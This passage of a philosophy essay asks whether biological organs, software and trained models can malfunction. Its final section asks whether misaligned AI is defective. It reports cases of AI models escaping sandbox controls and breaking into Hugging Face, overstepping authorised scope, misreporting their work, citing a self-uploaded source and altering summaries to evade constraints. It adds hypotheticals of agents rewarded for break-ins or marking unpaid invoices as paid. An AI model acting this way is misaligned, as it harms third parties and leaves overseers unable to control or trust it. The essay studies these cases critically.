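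David Enoch raises a further objection by asking why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", a creature much like an agent but without the aim that is supposed to define agency. A constitutivist can answer that someone who asks for a reason is already engaged in practical reasoning and so has the aim. But that may show only that the person can't avoid having the aim. A prisoner forced to play chess all day can't avoid the rules, but he may still have no reason to care whether he wins.

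Even if Silverstein can answer Enoch, his theory doesn't show that functions in general have authority. He says the aim of action matters because it is also the aim of practical reasoning, not merely because it is an aim. Hearts, staplers and distorter genes don't reason about what to do, so his theory doesn't imply that their functions give anyone a reason.

### What is left to disagree about

Deflationists and many normativists therefore agree that a heart's function doesn't give anyone a reason by itself. Millikan and Neander don't need the function to prescribe anything, and Franssen thinks the reasons come from what users of artefacts want. The two sides may merely use the word "normative" differently.

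Finlay considers the same worry about moral philosophy. Derek Parfit had claimed that many of his apparent opponents meant something else by "normative". Finlay agrees that the word is ambiguous but thinks philosophers may still share a subject. They all want to understand a familiar kind of judgement, such as a person's conclusion that she ought to do something, but they disagree about what makes such judgements special.

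Finlay thinks genuinely normative judgements can be about exactly the same facts as merely formal ones. They are special because the person making them already wants the relevant end. Parfit imagined a man trapped in a burning hotel who concludes that he ought to jump. Finlay points out that the man takes his wish to live for granted and judges what he has to do to survive.

Suppose a patient's wife and a medical student both say that his heart ought to pump harder. They may mean the same thing and have the same evidence. On Finlay's view, the wife's judgement has a special force because she wants her husband to live, while the student may only be answering an exam question. This would explain why we feel we ought to respond to a failing heart but not to a failing distorter gene. We nearly always want hearts to work, so we can easily mistake the force of that wish for a feature of the heart's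 function.

Finlay also distinguishes what the speaker wants from what the person being judged wants. If the patient would rather die than have an operation, his wife's claim that he ought to have it expresses what she wants for him, but it needn't connect with anything he wants. A heart wants nothing, so any such force in a judgement about a heart has to come from what people want. Finlay doesn't claim to have proved his theory, and he acknowledges that it may not be able to explain how people deliberate about what to want. But even without the whole theory, we can see that someone could move too easily from "this heart fails, so we must act" to "this gene fails, so we must act". The first inference relies on our wanting the patient to live, and nothing similar supports the second.

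The two sides can still disagree about whether a heart literally fails. Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, quotes William James's view that survival becomes a standard only when an onlooker treats it as one. Bauer doesn't agree that all norms depend on minds, but he thinks selection theorists have to answer James. Some lineages die out and others don't, and it isn't obvious that the survivors have met any standard. An effect also doesn't become a function just because it matters to an explanation. The Moon's gravity explains the tides and its magnetic field doesn't, but making tides isn't the Moon's function.

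Bauer also points out that norms in human life help to regulate what people do, whereas a standard drawn from selection history seems not to affect whether a lineage survives. He treats cases without targeted correction, or with only a history of correction, as imitations of norms. This would put his account of norms closer to Schroeder's account, which bases functions on regulation, than to Millikan's. Millikan could reply that a forgotten shopping list is still a standard for what is in the trolley, even though it no longer regulates anything. But someone wrote the list to guide the shopping, which is not true of any standard for the heart.

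Suppose a valve tears in a deer's heart after all humans have died out. A normativist who says that the valve fails a standard of its own has to explain what this adds to the facts about the leak and the valve's history. It can't add a reason for someone to mend the valve, because nobody is left to have one.

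## Whether software and trained models can malfunction

Programs have functions as clearly as staplers do, since people write them to do particular jobs. But a program has no parts that can rust, as a stapler does. *When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014) explains that, in theory, software can't break, so any bug found later must be a flaw in the original design or implementation.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) develop this common view in *On malfunctioning software*, where they argue that a program has a function but can't fail to perform it in the way a stapler can. They think software is a counterexample to Millikan's claim that members of any functional category can be defective.

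### From specification to running program

Floridi and colleagues describe software at several levels of abstraction, meaning levels of description that each include some facts and leave out others. They use a program that calculates factorials, but a sorting program has the same levels:

1. **Specification:** put a list of numbers in order, smallest first.
2. **Function definition:** a list of whole numbers goes in and a list of whole numbers comes out.
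3. **Algorithm:** compare each number with its right-hand neighbour, swap them if the left one is larger, and repeat until there is nothing to swap.
4. **Program:** the algorithm written out in a programming language.
5. **Physical implementation:** a machine with enough memory runs it.

A screwdriver has no fourth level, because its makers go straight from the design to plastic and metal. Software needs a further step, in which a compiler and other tools turn the written program into a file a machine can execute. Floridi and colleagues treat the compiled program as the type and each copy of the executable file as a token.

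Errors can enter at any level. Someone writing a sorting program may choose an algorithm that doesn't sort, mistype a line, or run the program on a machine with a faulty memory chip. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero 2013) classifies such errors and finds that "malfunction", as philosophers of artefacts typically use the word, covers only one type.

### Dysfunction and misfunction

Floridi and colleagues say that a token *dysfunctions* if it performs its function less reliably or less effectively than we can justifiably expect of its type. (Barandiaran uses the word more broadly.) A starter motor with a few missing teeth is unreliable because it sometimes fails to start the car. A cracked windscreen wiper is ineffective because it leaves streaks. But a cheap dart gun that often misses isn't dysfunctioning if it hits as often as others of the same model. Nor is a badly designed pen that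 hardly writes, because no pen of that design writes better.

A thing *misfunctions* if it does its job but also has a harmful side effect. For example, one model of film camera took good pictures but could overheat and burn the user. Floridi and colleagues treat not burning people as a constraint on how the camera should do its job, not as part of its function. If its function were to take pictures *without burning anyone*, the camera would have failed to perform its function. They object that the list of harms to exclude would then never end.

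But not every harmful side effect is a misfunction. Exhaust fumes give people some reason not to drive, so Franssen's definition seems to count every petrol car as malfunctioning. Floridi and colleagues therefore add that the effect must be avoidable, meaning that comparable things could do the same job without it. One model of oven, sold without a proper heat shield, scorched the floor beneath it. Other ovens don't do this, so the whole model misfunctioned. Floridi and colleagues allow that exhaust fumes could also come to count as a misfunction if clean cars become available at a similar cost.

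### Why a program supposedly can't dysfunction

Their argument about software runs roughly as follows:

1. A token dysfunctions only if it performs worse than we can expect of its type.
2. All copies of a program contain the same instructions, so they all perform equally well on sound hardware.
3. If one copy performs worse than the others, the hardware is therefore at fault.
4. If every copy does the wrong thing, the mistake is in the design, and only the designer is responsible.

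A single copy can't misfunction either, because there are no normal copies to compare it with. In 2008, an update to the game EVE Online used a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file the operating system needed to start. Several thousand computers then failed to start. Any copy of the update would have done the same, so Floridi and colleagues trace the fault to the design.

They allow that a *type* of software can misfunction, but only in comparison with another type. They imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types some English, switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text. OpenOffice Writer does the same job without restarting, so Word misfunctions by comparison. If Word were the only word processor, we could compare it with a possible program that met the same requirements without restarting. They still doubt that this is a genuine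 misfunction, because the cause is always a mistake in the design or the specification.

### A sorting program with the wrong comparison

Suppose a programmer writes the sorting program but reverses the comparison, so that it swaps two neighbours when the left one is *smaller*. Given the list 3, 1, 2, it leaves 3 and 1 alone, swaps 1 and 2, and returns 3, 2, 1, although the customer asked for 1, 2, 3. Every machine runs the program exactly as written and returns the same result.

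Floridi and colleagues discuss a similar mistake, in which a program meant to multiply two numbers adds them instead. They say we should judge the program by whether it adds, which it does perfectly. By the same reasoning, the customer has a program that correctly sorts numbers from largest to smallest, and only the programmer has failed. Dewhurst, in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, agrees that a physically sound machine doesn't miscompute because of a programmer's error. In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation* (2020), he concludes that there are only hardware problems and programming errors.

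This standard is too easy to meet. Suppose the slip instead makes the program sort correctly except that it never moves a 7 to the right. Nobody is likely to want that, but the program still does exactly what its code specifies. If the code sets the standard, no program running on a sound machine can fall short of it. Cummins's definition has the same consequence for weak hearts.

The programmer's mistake doesn't rule out a defect in the program. If a roof leaks because the roofer was careless, the roof still leaks. The program returns the wrong list every time someone runs it, and may still do so years after the programmer has died. Baker counts bad design as a source of malfunction, and on Franssen's account the customer has a reason not to use this program for the job he ordered it for.

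Floridi and colleagues come close to allowing this. If every camera of one model failed to take pictures, they say, we could describe the model as dysfunctioning in comparison with the more general type "camera". We could likewise compare the faulty program with the more general type "program for sorting numbers, smallest first". They use a general type like this to explain how Word could misfunction, and it seems that a program's dysfunction could be explained the same way. Their conclusion then holds only in the sense that no copy of a program is worse than the other copies.

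A corrupted file is an awkward exception even to this. Floridi and colleagues ask whether software malfunctions if a scratch on a CD-ROM corrupts one of its instructions, and they are inclined to blame the hardware. But if someone transfers the corrupted file to a computer with no faulty hardware, the program still goes wrong. They could say that the corrupted file is now a different program, which runs exactly as written. Davies says much the same about hearts that can't pump. A similar reply works against both arguments, since a thing can belong to a type because of how it came about. The corrupted file was copied from a good copy in the usual way, so we can call it a bad copy of the original program.

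### Who controls what a program does

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, find two assumptions behind the claim that every software failure is either a hardware failure or a design error. One is *complete control*, the idea that a software engineer fully determines what the machine will do. The other is *self-containedness*, the idea that the software through which she does this is a single unit that doesn't depend on anything outside it. They find both assumptions throughout the literature on software engineering, and reject both.

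They reject complete control because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. A program with 30 independent yes-or-no choices has about a billion paths, and checking them all at a thousand tests a second would take twelve days. With 60 choices, it would take more than 36 million years. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software intensive science*, similarly explain how the number of paths limits standard methods of correcting errors.

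This is a good reason not to blame an engineer for every fault, but a mistake that nobody could have found may still be a design error.

The objection to self-containedness is more serious. De Haas and Houkes point out that many people and processes now come between an engineer and the running program. As a result, software may perform badly even though the hardware is sound and nobody has made a design error. For example, a program that sorts names may rely on the operating system for alphabetical order. German settings usually treat *ä* like *a*, while Swedish settings put it after *z*. If the computers in a Swedish office have German settings, the program will produce lists that look wrong to everyone there, although another copy works perfectly next door. The programmer had good reason to rely on the system, and the system's order is correct for German. The technician who set up the computers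 may never have heard of the program.

Floridi and colleagues consider a simpler case, in which a compiler mistranslates a correct program. They blame the compiler, which is also software and has its own designer. Blaming one piece works when that piece is faulty, but in the Swedish office each piece does what its own designer intended.

The name-sorting program's failure may not be a malfunction, because a malfunction comes from the thing's own condition and this failure may come entirely from unsuitable surroundings. De Haas and Houkes claim only to undermine the argument that software *can't* malfunction, not to show that it does.

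The two views have different implications for engineers. A stapler manufacturer can sometimes blame a failure on wear or a bad batch of steel. If Floridi and colleagues are right, software engineers have no such excuse, and de Haas and Houkes note that this gives software engineers more extensive responsibilities than the makers of other artefacts. On de Haas and Houkes's own view, a failure doesn't by itself show that an engineer made a mistake. In a short post about the paper, de Haas (2025) writes that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed or who could have anticipated it. The programmer who reversed the comparison still has no excuse, because a test with three numbers would have revealed her mistake.

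### When nobody writes the rule

The sorting program contains a wrong line, but a neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which nobody writes by hand. During training, another program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers closer to the right answers for a set of examples. *Why deep learning needs its own debugging tools* (2026) contrasts such networks with conventional programs, which fail at an identifiable line. When a network behaves wrongly, the cause is spread across its many weights.

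Floridi and colleagues don't discuss trained models, so applying their argument to one extends it. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on messages its staff have labelled, and the filter then blocks appointment letters from hospitals. The training program has no bugs and the computers work properly. We can still call this a design error, perhaps because the examples included too few letters from hospitals. But if the staff chose the examples with reasonable care, our only reason for saying they made an error may be that the filter went wrong, in which case calling it a design error doesn't explain the failure.

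The filter's specification is also incomplete. Unlike "smallest first", which determines the right answer for every list of numbers, "block spam" doesn't determine what to do with a newsletter that someone signed up for and no longer reads. The staff's labels cover only 10,000 messages, so if the filter does something odd with a message unlike any of those, there may be no fact about what it was supposed to do.

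Developers can set a standard for the filter's overall performance instead. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) describes such standards as contracts, for instance to keep accuracy above 90%. A filter that is 96% accurate meets this contract and still misfiles 40 messages in every thousand, so a wrong answer needn't be a malfunction. Campolo (2025) describes a broader shift in the treatment of error, from statisticians who used regular patterns of error to reveal a normal type to machine learning developers who use errors to refine the behaviour they want.

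Whether the filter fails can then depend on which contract somebody has adopted. Suppose it wrongly blocks 18 of 900 wanted messages in English and 12 of 100 in Welsh. The overall error rate is 3%, which may seem acceptable, but the rate for Welsh messages is 12%. Ferrario gives the example of a contract that limits such errors to 7.5% across demographic groups, and the filter fails by that standard. Manganini (2025), in *Bias and Miscomputation*, a doctoral thesis that Primiero supervised, extends the idea of miscomputation to this area and develops a framework for unfairness in machine learning.

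### Good types and bad tokens

Every copy of the trained filter has the same weights, so no copy is worse than the others. Some models choose their answers partly at random, but any undamaged copy is as likely to give a particular answer as another with the same settings. In this respect, the argument about written programs also applies to trained models.

But unlike copying a program, running the same training procedure again can produce a different model, because training usually starts from random weights. Suppose the company runs the procedure twenty times. Nineteen of the filters let through at least 97% of hospital letters, and the twentieth lets through only 60%. If the training procedure is the design and each filter is one of its products, the twentieth filter is less reliable than we can justifiably expect of its type. Like a badly made stapler from a good factory, it therefore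 dysfunctions by Floridi and colleagues' definition, even though the hardware isn't faulty and the design contains no mistake.

The comparison requires other filters. If the company trains one filter and sends copies to a million customers, nobody can tell whether a good training procedure happened to produce a poor filter or the procedure itself is poor. The more expensive the training, the less likely anyone is to repeat it twenty times to find out.

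A repairer can compare an electric kettle with its standard design, but Ferrario argues that AI systems such as the filter typically have no standard configuration, because many different models can meet the same contract equally well. He also counts retraining as redesign. On his view, a company that retrains its filter to let hospital letters through has redesigned it, whereas someone who turns round the spring in a stapler has only repaired it.

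It is also harder to say when a trained model misfunctions. We can easily imagine Word without the restart, but nobody may know whether a trained model could have weights that remove a harmful side effect and keep everything useful. Floridi and colleagues say that the better alternative must be comparably useful and available without extraordinary effort. If nobody can yet build a spam filter that catches as much spam without losing some hospital letters, those losses are more like an unavoidable side effect, such as exhaust fumes, than a misfunction, such as a scorched floor. If a rival company later released a better filter, the original could then count as misfunctioning even though it hadn't changed.

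A model can also get worse at its job without changing. Suppose spammers adopt new wording and a spam filter's accuracy falls from 93% to 85%. In a simple scoring scheme that Ferrario uses as an illustration, a system scores 1 if its accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is from 70% up to 90%, and 0 below that. The filter's score falls from 1 to 0.5, though its weights are the same. Pale moths near Manchester were in the same position when soot blackened the trees and their wings stopped hiding them. The filter is failing, but it isn't malfunctioning if its function was to catch the spam of its day.

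The assumption of complete control is even less plausible for the engineers who trained the filter than for someone who writes a program, since the engineers didn't choose the weights. They did choose the training examples and the tests, and they released the filter. If they never tested it on hospital letters, a patient who missed an appointment because the filter blocked a letter can reasonably blame them, even if nobody can say which weights caused the error.

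## What it means to call a misaligned AI defective

A spam filter that blocks hospital letters malfunctions by doing a simple job badly. Writers on AI safety also speak of malfunction when a system does difficult work well but does something nobody wanted. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It lists "reliability challenges" and "loss of control" under malfunctions. A system that keeps making mistakes and a system that nobody can control any more therefore both count as malfunctioning, although the second may be doing exactly what its training made it do.

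The other common word is "misalignment". OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says the framework defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour that isn't consistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one of the cases, in which a model used a programming language to answer a question about the sizes of lakes. When the user asked for a source, the model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite it, and didn't tell the user.

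In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's models got round the controls that cut them off from the internet during a security test, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Großmann's *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that investigated the break-in, called it a "misalignment incident". Großmann adds that METR and OpenAI both count unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment, whether or not it does any harm.

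OpenAI also distinguishes "misalignment incidents" from "misalignment properties of our models" in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. This is close to the difference between a car that is malfunctioning and a car that has a malfunction. Calling a model defective attributes a property to it, and one incident is weak evidence of a property. OpenAI warns that its six reports don't show how often its models misbehave.

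### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra to do complicated work with little human help and planned to release it in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back for instructions, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, also reports, citing the New York Times, that the model didn't meet safety standards.

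Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in one respect, showing less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a difficult task is finished. Jain said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

News reports often mention a separate incident on 20 September, when a model in training got past network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. That incident involved a different model, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

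OpenAI has since released GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It says GPT-6.1 Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. So OpenAI released a model with a fault related to one that Jain had described.

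The accounts of function give different verdicts on GPT-6.1 Astra:

| Source of the standard | Fact needed | Verdict | Whose reasons, if anyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical norm (Boorse) | How often comparable models overstep their authority | Depends on the models and the test | Nobody's |
| Causal role (Cummins) | What the model's tendencies contribute to a capacity that someone wants to explain | Not defective | Nobody's |
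| Selection history (Millikan) | What training favoured, if training counts as selection | Depends on the training; perhaps working properly | Nobody's |
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran) | Whether the model keeps itself going | No standard of its own | Nobody's |
| Maker's purpose (Baker) | What OpenAI built it to do | Malfunctions when it oversteps in proper use | OpenAI's, while it wants the limits kept |
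| User's reasons (Franssen) | Whether its features count against using it for authorised work | Malfunctioning | Those of anyone who wants work done within limits |
| Social institution (Scheele) | Which uses society supports with rights and duties | None yet, because OpenAI didn't release it | Customers' and other people's, after a release |

The statistical verdict is unstable because there are so few models to compare. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The news reports give no figure for GPT-6.1 Astra. If it was 10%, the model did much worse than GPT-6 Astra but better than the other two models' average of 24%. Another test might even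 reverse the order of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation.

On Cummins's definition, the function of the model's persistence depends on which capacity we want to explain. Its function could be to get work finished or to get the model into places it has no permission to enter, and the persistence performs both functions well.

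The organizational theory of function applies only to systems that maintain themselves, and OpenAI's models don't, because OpenAI's staff supply the computers and the power. A system that earned money and rented its own servers might qualify. But it would then be judged by whether it kept running, and ignoring an order to shut down might be the best way to meet that standard.

Baker's account gives the clearest verdict. OpenAI built the model to do people's work within the limits those people set, so on her account it malfunctions when a competent user sets clear limits and it goes beyond them. She also requires that the intended function be physically possible, and OpenAI's test can include impossible tasks. A model that can't finish such a task isn't malfunctioning, but it could still stop and report that it can't finish. GPT-6 Astra's score in OpenAI's test suggests that a model of this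 kind can at least stay within the user's limits.

### Behaviour that training rewarded

Suppose a developer trains an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and in 100 attempts it encounters a locked server. In 60 of them it breaks in and finishes the task, and in the other 40 it stops and asks for permission. The scoring program gives one point for a finished task and nothing for an unfinished one, so only the break-ins earn points. Training makes the behaviour that earned points more likely, and after many rounds the agent nearly always breaks in.

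If training counts as selection, breaking in is a function of the agent, much as destroying rival sperm is the function of the distorter gene. The agent breaks in because doing so got earlier versions past locked servers. By that standard, an agent that failed to break in would be defective. But the developer wanted an agent that respects locks, so by the developer's purpose the agent fails whenever it breaks in.

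GPT-6.1 Astra may have been trained quite differently. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse at staying in scope. Whether its overstepping counts as a malfunction on a selection-history account depends on the cause. Training may have favoured persistence, with overstepping as a side effect that never helped to earn a reward. Overstepping would then have no function of its own, like the thump of the heart. Alternatively, an early stage of training may have favoured staying within scope, and a later stage may have weakened that tendency. We could then say that the tendency no longer performs its function. But a theorist who ties functions to recent selection might say that it has lost that function, as the wings of flightless birds have lost the function of flying.

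These verdicts all depend on the claim that training can give a system functions, which philosophers disputed in 2026. They mainly wanted to know whether a pattern of activity in a language model can represent things in the world, such as governments or fruit, or only words. On one popular theory, what an internal state represents depends on its function. Some philosophers argue that training gives these states functions by keeping the ones that carry useful information.

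*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises the difficulty that current language models may not have the kind of selection history this theory requires. They first learn to predict large amounts of text (pre-training), and developers then adjust them using examples and people's judgements of their answers (fine-tuning). The paper concludes that the internal states of pre-trained models represent only statistics about what occurs together in text, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. If each stage set a standard for behaviour, the two standards could conflict. For example, a model that declines to complete an insult may meet the standard set by fine-tuning while predicting the text poorly.

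It is also unclear what training selects, because developers usually adjust one set of weights repeatedly, whereas natural selection depends on some organisms leaving more offspring than their rivals. Garson's broader idea of selection, which requires only that some things outlast others, fits training better. But anyone who applies it to training still has to explain why it doesn't give a function to the hardness of pebbles on a beach, since harder pebbles outlast softer ones.

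*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* defends an alternative to functions drawn from causal history. On this account, a system has a "deployment function" of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot can therefore have the function of answering factual questions even if it was trained only to predict the next word. A part of the system has the function of doing whatever it does to help the system perform its function, even if no engineer knows about it. For example, the ancient Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and some of its minerals formed tiny plates that resist cracking. On this account, forming the plates was the minerals' function, even though the Romans couldn't have known about them.

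The main argument for deployment functions is that researchers who study the inside of a model usually want to know how its parts help or hinder the work we use it for now. That seems true of GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI's engineers discovered that they had accidentally rewarded overstepping, they would presumably still call it a fault, even though the reward would explain why the model does it.

But "design, deploy or use" covers too many people. If a burglar uses an agent to open a locked server and the agent refuses, it fails to perform one of its deployment functions, although it may be doing what its makers intended. The account of parts also faces an old problem for Cummins, that a part which contributes nothing has no function and so cannot malfunction. The paper avoids this by describing a malfunctioning part as one that fails to make its "characteristic" contribution, but then someone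 has to decide what is characteristic of a part that may have no counterpart in any other model.

### Doing a task badly and doing the wrong thing well

Suppose a company uses two agents to process its invoices. The first sometimes reads a 7 as a 1 when a scan is faint. The second is asked to reduce the number of unpaid invoices, and marks them all as paid without paying them. Clearer scans would fix the first agent's errors, but would only help the second find more invoices to mark. If the company removed the second agent's access to the "paid" button, the agent might delete the invoices instead.

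Both agents are malfunctioning relative to the company's purpose, and in both the fault lies in the agent rather than its surroundings. But the first can't do its task reliably, while the second competently pursues the wrong aim, like the reflex that keeps high blood pressure high.

*Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on competing uses of the word "alignment", contrasts harms from incompetence with harms from "misdirected competence". On one use, a system is misaligned if its answers fall short of what a fully competent system would do for its users, which makes the first invoice agent misaligned. On another, a system is misaligned if it works towards undesirable effects in the world, which fits the second agent better.

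People who use the word in these two ways may want opposite things. Researchers who stop a language model from inventing facts have made it better aligned in the first sense. Someone who fears that AI systems will take control might object that the researchers have also made the model more capable, and so better at evading human oversight if its aims are bad. GPT-6.1 Astra may be a small example of this tension, because it gave up less easily but overstepped its authority more often. If we call both giving up and overstepping "malfunctions" without distinguishing them, we may count a fix for one as progress and miss that it has made the other worse.

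It isn't always obvious which kind of fault a model has. An agent may enter a server without permission because it has misjudged what it has permission to do. That explanation doesn't fit at least one of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in. Großmann quotes its written reasoning, which describes the attack as "outside intended scope" but justifies going on, on the grounds that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it too. Such reasoning may become less useful as evidence because future models may learn to omit, shape or hide it, as research mentioned in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* suggests. The news reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't quote any of its reasoning, so its inaccurate accounts of its work could come from an aim of appearing to succeed or just from keeping poor track of what it had done.

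### Intentions supplied after the event

If the maker's purpose sets the standard, somebody must have had that purpose before the system acted. Großmann objects that people can easily supply it afterwards. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that someone would have endorsed. With so many candidates, we can nearly always find an intention that a harmful result went against, so calling a system "misaligned" would mean little more than that the result was bad.

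Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. It would have done well by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If transformers later caused severe harm, someone who judged the system by its results could call it misaligned in retrospect, although nothing about it had changed. Großmann proposes setting the target in advance, much as courts judge negligence by what people could have known when they acted.

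OpenAI seems to have done this for GPT-6.1 Astra. It had already tested whether GPT-6 Astra stayed within scope, so it didn't invent the standard to condemn the later model. OpenAI built that test because of the Hugging Face break-in, but it had tried to isolate the models involved from the internet before they escaped. That is good evidence that it already intended them to stay offline, rather than deciding so in hindsight.

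It's harder to call an AI defective when nobody has written down the standard it should meet. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts defining a system's purpose and assessing whether it works as specified under separate headings, and a system can work as specified without serving its purpose. The company whose agent marked unpaid invoices as paid had never told it not to, because nobody thought of it. If only explicit instructions count, the agent did as it was told.

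To allow for unstated intentions without judging by results, we can ask what people would have said the day before. The manager would have immediately ruled out marking unpaid invoices as paid if someone had suggested it. Anyone who asks for a source about lakes wants something that supports the answer independently, which a file uploaded by the model can't do. Suppose, however, that a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight, gets one with a long stopover and misses a wedding because of fog at the second airport. If she would have accepted the stopover when asked the day before, the agent did what she wanted and missing the wedding was bad luck.

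Sometimes there is no answer to this question. People may disagree about what they want from a system or have no view at all, and Großmann points out that AI systems can change what people want. In such cases there may be no fact about whether the system malfunctioned, but we can still say that it did harm and ask who should have prevented it. His objection is therefore a good reason to be careful when appealing to intentions, but it doesn't show that every harm will count as misalignment. The traveller's missed wedding doesn't count, because we can describe what she wanted without mentioning how the journey ended.

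### "It departs from what we want"

An AI can depart from what we want without being defective. Customers want cheaper models, but a high price isn't a defect. An agent that refuses to break into other people's servers for a burglar isn't defective either. When an agent misses a deadline because of a power cut, the fault is in its surroundings. So if a deflationist says that calling GPT-6.1 Astra defective only means that it departs from what we want, that definition is too broad when taken literally.

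The paraphrase also covers too little. If OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra and nobody wanted anything from it any more, it would still be a model that oversteps the limits its makers built it to respect, just as a stapler with its spring in backwards is still faulty after it has been thrown away.

The deflationist can do better with a longer version: "Because of its own weights, this model oversteps limits that its makers built it to respect and that its users can reasonably rely on." This excludes the price, the burglar and the power cut, and it stays true of an abandoned model if we read "users" as anyone who might use it. It gives a customer a warning and an engineer a place to start looking. Each part states an ordinary fact except "reasonably", which a fuller version could replace with what the makers told people and how the model did in tests.

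The longer paraphrase seems to lose nothing important. "Defective" is shorter and often suggests that somebody ought to act, but the deflationist can add that people who want the limits kept have a reason not to use the model. Baker would insist that the malfunction is a real feature of the world, but the deflationist can accept that the makers had a purpose and that the model fails to serve it. The short paraphrase loses more, because an engineer using it couldn't distinguish a fault in the model from a result that merely disappointed someone.

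### What "defective" doesn't establish

OpenAI described some of GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour as deceptive. When we call a person deceptive, we normally imply that they meant to mislead someone. An inaccurate report doesn't show this by itself, since a stuck fuel gauge also gives one. Some of OpenAI's other cases look more purposeful. ITPro reports that an unreleased model altered the summaries it used to continue its work, in order to disregard its normal constraints. But even purposeful behaviour needn't be wicked. Before we blamed the model as we blame a person, we would want to know whether it understood that it was wronging somebody, and we can't infer that from its failure to meet its makers' standard.

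Being defective also doesn't give the model a reason to change. OpenAI had a reason not to release it, and people who want their limits respected would have a reason not to use it. If the model can't act for reasons, it has none of its own. A future system that could act for reasons might, like McDowell's wolf, be able to agree that it was defective as a tool and still ask why it should care.

Such a system might still have a strong reason not to break into Hugging Face, because the break-in would harm other people. But it would have the same reason if its makers had built it to break in, and in that case it would be defective if it acted well by refraining.

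Makers sometimes have bad purposes. Suppose an insurer trains an agent to reject valid claims, and it keeps approving them. The agent is defective by the insurer's standard, but the insurer's customers may benefit from the defect. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what sacrifices. He points out that a system can perform almost perfectly and be fully transparent, yet serve one group while disadvantaging another. His example is software that predicts crime from records of past arrests. The records may be biased, and the communities most affected by the predictions have the least opportunity to correct them.

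Even OpenAI's more reasonable standard involves a choice about whose interests matter. Jain called the balance between safety and other qualities a trade-off, and it may help some people while harming others. An agent that never gives up is useful to a customer who wants the work finished, but it may harm whoever owns the server it breaks into.
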